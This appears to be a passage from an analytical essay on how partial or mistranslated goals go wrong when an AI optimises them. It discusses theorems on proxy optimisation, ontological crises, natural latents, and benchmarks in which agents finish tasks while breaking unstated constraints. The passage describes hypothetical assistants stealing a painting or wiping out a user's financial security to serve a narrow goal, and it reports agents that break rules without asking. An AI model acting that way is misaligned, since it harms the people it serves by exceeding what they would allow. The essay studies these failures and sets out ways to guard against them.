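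Von Wright's reading removes this effect by comparing "the first survives and the second dies" with "the second survives and the first dies". The agent is indifferent between these. A researcher can do the same with a person or a language model by adding the missing detail to both descriptions and asking again. If the preference disappears, it probably came from beliefs about what the shorter descriptions left out.

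## Why is a partial description of what we value risky to optimise?

The details a description leaves out matter even more when somebody acts on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013, first published in 1993) that we can't evaluate a proposition from the probabilities and utilities of worlds alone. Its merit also depends on how it comes true and who controls the remaining details.

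Pearl illustrates both points. In a drought, the consequences of wet ground depend on whether we found it wet or watered it ourselves. And if we average over the worlds in which a proposition is true, we assume that the agent will do nothing to influence which of them occurs. News that Joe has gone to get his gun is less alarming if you can leave in the next taxi. The advice "you ought to get some food" likewise assumes that someone will eat the food and not leave it to rot in the car.

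Suppose the agent with the bare wall asks an assistant to put a painting on it. By Jeffrey's rule, "a painting on the wall" is worth 4 to her, an average over the ways she expects a painting to get there. If the assistant always buys on credit, she will get a painting and a debt, an outcome worth 2 to her. If he can find a painting that leaves her free of debt, the outcome will be worth 10.

Now suppose she remembers that thieves supply some paintings. She moves 0.001 of her credence from "painting, in debt" to worlds with a stolen painting, which have utility −50. The desirability of a painting becomes

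(0.1 × 10 + 0.299 × 2 + 0.001 × (−50)) / 0.4 = 3.87.

The possibility of theft lowers the expected utility of getting a painting by only 0.13, because she thinks that just one painting in 400 is stolen. But if the assistant finds that theft is the cheapest way to get a painting, he will steal one, and the utility of that outcome for her is −50.

Jeffrey's rule is not at fault, because "there is a painting on my wall" and "this assistant gets me a painting" are different propositions. If she knew the assistant's methods, she would value the second at −50. The figure of 3.87 depends on how paintings usually get onto walls. An assistant who looks for the cheapest way has no reason to choose a usual one, and a more resourceful assistant has more ways to choose from.

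### When the goal omits an attribute

The assistant did harm because theft happened to be cheap. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a more systematic danger. In their model, a human gives a powerful robot a goal that mentions only some of the things she cares about. They make these assumptions:

- The human cares about L attributes, each measured by a number. Her utility U is continuous, and more of any attribute is always better.
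- Resources are limited. A state of the world is feasible only if its cost C is at most zero, and C is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot's goal is continuous and mentions fewer than L attributes. More of any attribute it mentions is always better.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its goal is as close as we like to the highest achievable level.

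Suppose the human cares about the art in her home, x, and her financial security, y, and her utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best she can do is 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. If the robot's goal includes only art, and security can't fall below 0, the robot ends with 4.25 of art and no security, which gives her a utility of 4.25.

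Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something its goal includes. This would improve its score, so the state wouldn't be final. The robot can therefore destroy financial security without disliking it, as long as security uses resources that could buy art.

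Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the human's losses have no limit. It concerns the set of states, ignoring the floors, where C is at most zero and utility is at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Then for every u, every goal of this kind and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that the human ends with utility u or less. The converse also holds.

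Compactness has this effect because, for any level of utility u, it guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u scores highest on the robot's goal. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state, reduce an omitted attribute and increase a mentioned one. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The robot's final state scores at least as high as this new state, so it must also be worth less than u.

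The example has a compact set for every u. If security can fall to −10, a crushing debt, the robot's art rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, but the human's total falls from 4.25 to −5.68. The robot makes this trade because its goal gives the loss no weight.

The theorem doesn't require utility to be additive, but it does assume that more of each attribute is better whatever the others are. The agent whose painting embarrasses her when she is in debt doesn't fit this assumption, so we would have to describe her concerns differently before applying the model to her.

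### Does optimisation have to make things worse?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the source of the example's numbers, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak, because the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low enough. With a floor of 0, the robot raises the human's total from 4 to 4.25 if she starts with 2 of each attribute, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if she starts with 3 of each.

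In another way compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. We could compress the human's utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Compactness would then fail, but the robot would still sacrifice her security for art.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If it holds and the world settles into a final state, that state will be worse than the present, because the robot drives every omitted attribute to its floor. Actual Balance holds when the human starts with 3 of each attribute, since the best she can have without security is 4.25, but not when she starts with 2 of each.

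Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to establish, but people can often judge whether it is true. The human only has to ask whether any amount of art would make up for losing all her security. She doesn't need a numerical utility function to answer, because the condition depends only on how she ranks states. Like the original theorem, though, Neth's argument is about the end of the process, not how soon things will get worse.

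Some researchers call a goal "hackable" if it ranks some policy above a better one, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this doesn't tell us whether optimising the goal will do good or harm. "More art" is hackable in this sense, but optimising it still helps the human who starts with 2 of each attribute.

### Describing more

To avoid this risk by mentioning every attribute, someone would have to name all the respects in which worlds matter to her. She would also have to say how they trade off, and ten yes-or-no attributes may need 1,024 numbers, one for each combination.

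*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that include every attribute we value but trade them off wrongly. Optimising such a goal leads to an efficient state, where nobody could increase one attribute without reducing another. If the feasible states are bounded, there is a goal of this kind that is certain to push true value down to a given level or below if and only if at least one efficient state has a true value that low. For example, a restaurant's agent may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

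In the example of art and security, however, wrong weights do much less damage than an omission. A goal that gives art three times its proper weight leads to a total of 6.23, compared with the best possible 6.64. With nine times the proper weight, the total is 5.17. The result is as bad as leaving security out with a floor of 0 only when the weight reaches 19 times the proper one.

A longer list of things we value can also introduce a mistake. People want money mostly for what it buys, so someone who adds it to the list may be counting a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the reward function gives a small reward for an intermediate step. An agent that maximises its average reward then stays at that step forever instead of going on to the real goal.

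Cross and colleagues also show that a goal can be accurate almost everywhere and still lead to disaster. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The agent's goal has the correct value for the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, so the agent chooses the crash. As with the stolen painting, a mistake about a tiny share of worlds hardly affects an average but can determine which world an optimiser picks. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

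In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a fixed goal that evaluates only outcomes, and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for it. For the result to be safe, the goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about its designer's preferences. Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the safety standard exceeds what an arbitrary goal would achieve.

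If the standard is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

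Marklund and colleagues' theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. They relax this assumption by letting outcomes form groups of equal value, but the groups' values are still independent of each other. Human values seem more regular, since someone who objects to stealing a painting will probably object to stealing a sculpture. Even so, Marklund and colleagues are right that fixing each failure after it appears won't make a goal safe if there are too many possible failures to list.

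They also prove a more encouraging result. Under a mild condition, an agent can do better with a goal that contains very little information than with no information, provided it doesn't optimise that goal too hard. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend research on designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. If one in 400 ordinary ways of getting a painting is theft, an assistant that picks at random from the cheapest tenth will steal at most one time in 40. This limits the danger without anyone having to mention theft, but it gives up some of the benefit of a capable assistant.

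### Leaving other things as they are

A different response is to penalise changes to attributes that the goal doesn't mention. In the extreme case, the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the goal values the mentioned attributes as the human does when the others stay at their present levels. Any increase in the robot's utility is then an equal increase in the human's.

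If she starts with 3 of art and 3 of security, the robot can raise art to 3.58 without touching her security. Her total rises to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But if she starts with 2 of art and 4 of security, she has no spare resources. The robot can do nothing, even though trading a little security for art would be an improvement.

A penalty on change treats the present world as special. A utility function over worlds needn't do this, because the present may be bad in ways the human would want to change. It is also unclear how to measure change, since two worlds differ in countless ways, most of which don't matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

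One could instead add "other things being equal" to the stated goal. On Doyle and Wellman's reading, "a painting is better, other things being equal" compares only worlds that match in other respects. A world with a stolen painting isn't a fair example, because someone has also been robbed in it. Unlike a penalty, which is a rule for the robot, the statement is a claim about the person's utilities, so an assistant can learn from it without assuming that she likes the present world.

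This reading still assumes someone can say which respects must match. It also gives no guidance when other things can't stay equal, as in the earlier case of borrowing money for a painting.

### Asking and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the human inspect the world at regular intervals and either change the robot's goal or switch it off. In the worst case, this doesn't help her. The robot might immediately destroy her security for slightly more art, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient and reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so serves its goal.

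The human should then mention the attributes to which her utility is most sensitive. Her sensitivity to an attribute is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resources it uses, or (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s). At 2 of art and 4 of security, her utility is four times as sensitive to art as to security. If the goal mentions only art, her total utility rises from 6 to 6.64, where the two sensitivities are equal. After that, more art makes her worse off, so she has to notice in time. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts.

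Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the goal includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed. This process reaches the best feasible state if U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less value and uses more resources than the last.

Neth objects that the human would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, even though she gave the robot a partial goal because she couldn't do this. He suggests that she instead stop the robot when her utility starts to fall, then look for a better goal. She would need to know much less about her utility function, only whether her utility is rising or falling. But harm may appear late or have causes other than the robot, and the robot must let her stop it.

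An assistant who is uncertain about her utility function can also ask before acting. Suppose he is 95% confident that she doesn't mind theft. Buying is worth 8 to her either way. Stealing is worth 10 if she doesn't mind, because it spares her savings, and −50 if she does. Stealing then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, compared with 8 for buying. If he asks first, he can steal if she doesn't mind and buy if she does, which gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, minus any utility lost by asking. He should ask unless that loss is more than 1.9.

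This assumes that at least one of the utility functions he considers distinguishes stolen paintings from others. If none do, he can be very uncertain about her taste in art and still see no reason to ask about theft. He must also be able to learn about her utilities from her answers, and those answers may depend on how he words the question.

### Filling the gaps as people would

These models may seem to leave out what systems trained on human writing can infer from a request. Such a system's training text mentions many paintings, so it can infer that people normally buy them. When someone asks it for a painting, it can treat her request as evidence of what she wants rather than as its whole goal, and fill in the rest from ordinary expectations, as a human decorator would.

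We shouldn't assume that a robot knows nothing about what its goal omits, since people manage to work under contracts that don't cover every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* uses the parallel with incomplete contracts to analyse the problem of giving AI systems the right objectives. But a robot that copies what people do won't necessarily do what the person it works for wants. If people steal one painting in 400, a robot that imitated them perfectly would also steal one in 400.

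Recent experiments suggest that language models fill some gaps in a request but miss others. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one task, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to hear a podcast. The model has to connect the earphones and detect that the sound is set mostly to one side. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks, though on average it met 72.7% of a task's requirements.

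These figures exaggerate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. The models also couldn't ask questions, and their makers have since released stronger models.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded whether they asked for help. The researchers wrote several versions of 48 computer tasks, leaving out different information or making it vague, and ran five models with four kinds of supporting software. "Constraints" here are rules about what an agent may do or access.

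| What the request leaves out | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as before but almost always broke a rule, and they rarely asked about the constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with full information, the share of successful runs would have risen by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were. An agent can carry on after overlooking a rule, but it may have to stop and ask if it doesn't know what to produce.

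The 4.7% is weaker evidence about ordinary expectations than it seems. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules that the requests no longer stated, and gave them tools that could break those rules. A new employee might have broken some of the rules too. Knowing how people perform with the same incomplete requests would help, because we learn little about common sense when an agent breaks a rule that no newcomer could guess.

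Other work suggests that models have room to improve. *UserBench* (2025) found that leading models struggled to discover and act on preferences that simulated users revealed gradually. *AURA* (2026) added a step in which an agent estimates the gap between a person's literal question and what they probably need, then decides how much to investigate. On 100 questions, this step raised coverage of unstated needs by 0.07, which was modest but statistically significant.

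An agent can use such an estimate only if it suspects something is missing. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state what an agent may do and which data it may access before describing the result they want. In the painting example, the agent would tell her assistant not to steal or borrow before telling him where to hang the picture.

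## What happens to values when the description of the world changes?

To follow orders not to steal or borrow, an assistant must be able to recognise theft and debt. The orders use the agent's way of describing the world, and the assistant's may be different. The set of possible worlds doesn't depend on any vocabulary, but writing down a utility function requires describing the worlds, and every way of describing them has a drawback.

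Suppose we describe worlds by listing the positions of particles or the values of fields. This description answers every physical question, but it doesn't include the word "painting". As Demski points out, if the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector. The agent with the painting would need a detector for paintings, another for debts and probably a third for people, since people owe debts to each other. Debts would be especially hard to detect, because a loan can exist as ink on paper, as data on a disk or only in two people's memories.

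An everyday description such as "a painting on the wall, free of debt" is short and clear, but it may not settle unusual cases, such as whether a screen that displays a portrait counts as a painting. Splitting the old outcome doesn't solve this. When the agent divided "painting, free of debt" into stolen and honestly bought, each new outcome still lay inside a single old one. In a new vocabulary, one term may cover parts of several old outcomes, or no term may correspond to the old ones.

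In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls the resulting difficulty an ontological crisis. An agent's "ontology" is its model of what the world contains. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

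An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own perceptions, since the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

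### Translating utilities into a new model

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends partly on chance, and the agent receives an observation. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ allow the same acts and observations, but their states differ.

The agent's utility function U applies only to the states of O₀. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then

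U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o),

where the sum runs over every old state o.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how their states are labelled. If the two models are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match. He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. For example, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an act there, and translate the prediction back. He measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A computer then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

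He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and matched the new centre cell almost equally to the two old middle cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

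The splitting matters if the old middle cells have different utilities. Suppose the four old cells had utilities of 0, 1, 4 and 10.

| New cell | Corresponding old cells | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or cell 3, with probability ½ each | 2.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 10 |

The 2.5 is an average, as in Jeffrey's rule, but the weights measure how well the new cell matches each old one, not the agent's credences about where it is. De Blanc suggests we may want to remove this distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in.

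The map also leaves out the agent's reasons for its utilities. Suppose a painting hangs at the right end, and the old cells had utilities of −3, −2, −1 and 0 because the agent dislikes each step it must walk to see the painting. De Blanc's method gives the new cells −3, −2, −1.5, −1 and 0. But the corridor is now longer, so counting steps gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With the translated utilities, the agent prefers an even chance of cell 3 or cell 5 (−0.75) to cell 4 (−1), although the two options are equally good when it counts steps.

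The method also never reports that a translation has failed. It assigns every new state probabilities that add up to 1, even if the old model was so mistaken that none of its states is a good match.

De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and available acts stay the same. He notes that people go through ontological crises too, and thinks we should find out how they reinterpret their values.

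### The pointers problem

A similar problem arises when two agents have different models and one tries to act for the other. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this problem using latent variables, the parts of a model that an agent infers instead of observing. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, as are most things people value, because people infer them from sensory data such as the light that reaches their eyes.

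Wentworth starts from two facts about human values that are hard to reconcile. People want things to be good, not just to look good, so their values concern the actual world. But people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values can't take a complete physical description as input. Their inputs are things like trees and happiness, as they appear in a person's model of the world, and some of those things may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helper should do.

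Hans hoped for a quiet ghost in his attic, but he also gives some credence to there being no ghost and has a utility for that case. If he learns that there are no ghosts, only his credences change. The problem is harder for a person whose model has ghosts in every possible world, because her utility function doesn't cover the world she lives in.

The pointers problem is to find which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and to define "correspond". Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI system asks her to rank possible worlds from pictures. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in a news photograph, but she doesn't mark down other worlds for killings that the pictures don't show. The system may infer that she only wants mass killings kept out of the news.

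If the system instead asks her to rank its possible actions, she has to predict their effects with her own model, which may be inaccurate or lack the necessary concepts. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering. The system can't always infer her values from her behaviour either. If she cares about the happiness of people whom none of her choices will ever affect, her choices can't show how much she cares.

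Someone helping another person may predict badly if he uses her model of the world, but his own model may not define the things she values. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, warns that the term "pointers problem" covers several related problems and that readers disagree about which is the main one.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, calls the problem very similar to de Blanc's, except that the translation is between a user and an AI system instead of between one agent's earlier and later models. She thinks the post neglects the fact that people learn. A person has a range of hypotheses about the world, held with different credences, rather than one fixed model.

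In Kosoy's proposal, the person's utilities apply to a fixed "ontological model" that leaves much about the world open. Every hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to the states of this model. The value of a state s is r(ι(s)), where r is the value function on the fixed model. For the agent with the painting, the fixed model might contain only the four combinations of painting and debt, with no firm rules about how one leads to another. A hypothesis about atoms would then include a map from arrangements of atoms to these four combinations.

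This approach keeps the utilities the same while the agent learns physics, and it explains how values can depend on a crude model without being mistaken. But the maps it uses are the detectors from the start of the section, and somebody still has to supply them. The approach also rules out from the beginning any hypothesis that doesn't fit the fixed model, so it helps the person who believes in ghosts only if her fixed model allows for a world without ghosts.

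### When translation is possible

The helper's description must determine the agent's. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines this relation for descriptions that are lists of numbers. If λ gives the agent's list and λ̂ gives the helper's, a linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ such that Ψ(λ̂(x)) = λ(x) for every x. Suppose the agent counts paintings, and her decorator counts oil paintings and watercolours separately. If those are the only kinds, Ψ adds his two numbers. If he instead keeps a single count of pictures and mirrors, no translation exists, because a room with one painting and a room with one mirror have the same description in his list.

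A definition like this helps only if we know both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure of a translation without knowing the other agent's concepts. In their set-up, Alice and Bob both have probabilistic models of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's with a latent variable Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

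- **Agreement on observables:** both models give the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so it fully explains any connection between them.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies a third condition:

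- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent variable is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Suppose the bank's ledger and the agent's own account book both show exactly how much she owes, and the rest of one book is unrelated to the rest of the other. Her debt is then a natural latent variable over the two books, because we can learn it from either book and, once we know it, reading one book gives us no more information about the other.

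The proof first assumes that Alice's latent variable Λᴬ is natural, so X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about it. Bob's latent variable must account for all the information X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's even in this case, X₁ must determine it. By the same argument, X₂ must determine it too.

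If Alice's utility u depends only on a natural latent variable Λᴬ, Bob can calculate it from his own variable Λᴮ, because there is some function f with Λᴬ = f(Λᴮ). The utility is then u(f(Λᴮ)). This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, but here the theorem guarantees that f exists.

If the conditions hold approximately, an approximate translation is still guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell test the main step of the proof on a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The coin is tossed in two batches of 1,000, and the side that comes up more often in each batch is recorded. Knowing which side won the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side won the first (a fair toss has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first batch's winner. In physics, the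 temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural, because it can be estimated from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

Many things people value don't satisfy the redundancy condition. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. We would care whether the names were there, but if somebody removed the plaque just before the launch, there might be no evidence of the removal anywhere else in the world. Bob's model might still include the plaque, but Alice has no guarantee that it does.

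Natural latent variables also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts become independent once we know some quantity that we can determine from each part alone. Even when both agents have the same concept, they still have to work out which word refers to it.

Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree only about the observables X₁ and X₂. An agent normally changes its model because the old one predicted badly, but the theorem can still apply if the old and new models agree about X₁ and X₂. A concept from classical physics can therefore survive in quantum physics if it is natural over things that classical physics predicted correctly. The theorem doesn't help with concepts that people formed from false beliefs, such as the happiness of ghosts.

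Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of how agents form concepts. The theory resembles the work on natural latent variables in its goals and methods. Eisenstat also wants to show that agents will have corresponding concepts if they agree about some given variables and organise their information well.

### Valuing propositions from the start

Demski thinks much of the difficulty comes from starting with physics. In the Bolker–Jeffrey theory, desirabilities belong to propositions, and the basic propositions need not be about particles. An agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so Demski gives them equal standing. The proposition "There is a painting on the wall" has a desirability before the agent learns any physics, and it stays in the algebra afterwards.

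The agent can then calculate the values of new physical propositions from the values of old ones. Let F be the proposition that the fields in the living room have a certain pattern. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that there is a painting given F, and cares about F only as a sign of a painting. If "painting" is worth 4 to her and "no painting" 6.67, then F is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6.67, or about 4.27. The calculation is the same as de Blanc's, except that the weights are ordinary credences, which removes the distinction that troubled him.

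On Demski's view, the agent can also be unsure of her values even when she knows all the physics. For example, she may know everything physical about the screen with the portrait and still not be sure whether it is as good as a painting. Demski rejects the view that a complete physical description leaves no uncertainty about utility.

Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real and that preferences should be about high-level concepts. But in her review of Demski's post, she calls the Bolker–Jeffrey theory only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirabilities after an observation. It would also need theorems showing that the result is useful for making decisions.

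The example of F supports her. The calculation was easy because it assumed a credence of 0.9 and that F mattered only as a sign of a painting. The theory requires such judgements to fit together, but doesn't supply them. So Demski seems right about where values should start, though that starting point alone doesn't determine how an agent should extend them.

### Valuing computations

Kosoy's second objection is that we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions. She and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021, and she summarizes it in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022). An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. "Physicalism" here means that the agent regards itself as an ordinary part of the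 universe.

In this theory, utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results. Each hypothesis can use its own vocabulary for physics, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations are running. The utility function therefore has the same domain whatever the physics. For example, someone who wants diamonds would care about computations that simulate the physics in which she defines "diamond".

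The bridge transform tests whether the physical world would be different if a computation had a different result. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.6, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

The theory gives only a minimum because some unexamined detail of the world might always depend on the program. The agent therefore can't rule out that computations are running without its having evidence of them. Since it judges by the worst case, it acts as if any harmful ones were running. The result is the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes the world worse.

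Suppose a person cares about two possible lives, one happy and one wretched. For each case, the right-hand column gives the lowest utility among all the cases in which at least the same lives exist.

| Lives that exist | Her utility | Value the theory can use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −5 |
| Only the happy life | 10 | 5 |
| Only the wretched life | −5 | −5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

She would prefer an empty universe to one with only the wretched life, but the theory treats the two as equally bad. Under the theory, no world can be worse than nothing, and an agent that cares only about its own experiences must regard death as the worst possible outcome. Most people's preferences aren't like this. Kosoy calls the principle the theory's main drawback, and in her review of Wentworth's post she says it is unclear whether the theory can reasonably be applied to humans.

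She has since devised a version without the principle. Its bridge transform assumes, roughly, that a computation runs only if the physics requires it, so wretched lives can count against a world. Oddly, though, an agent with no idea how computations and physics are related will conclude with confidence that they aren't related at all. The theory still lacks results about how well such agents learn.

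Both versions assume that only computations matter. If a computer somewhere simulated the agent's living room in enough detail, the simulation would count for as much as the room. Some people would accept this, but a collector who wants an original El Greco probably would not. The assumption would then change her values, even though the theory is meant to preserve them when our description of physics changes.
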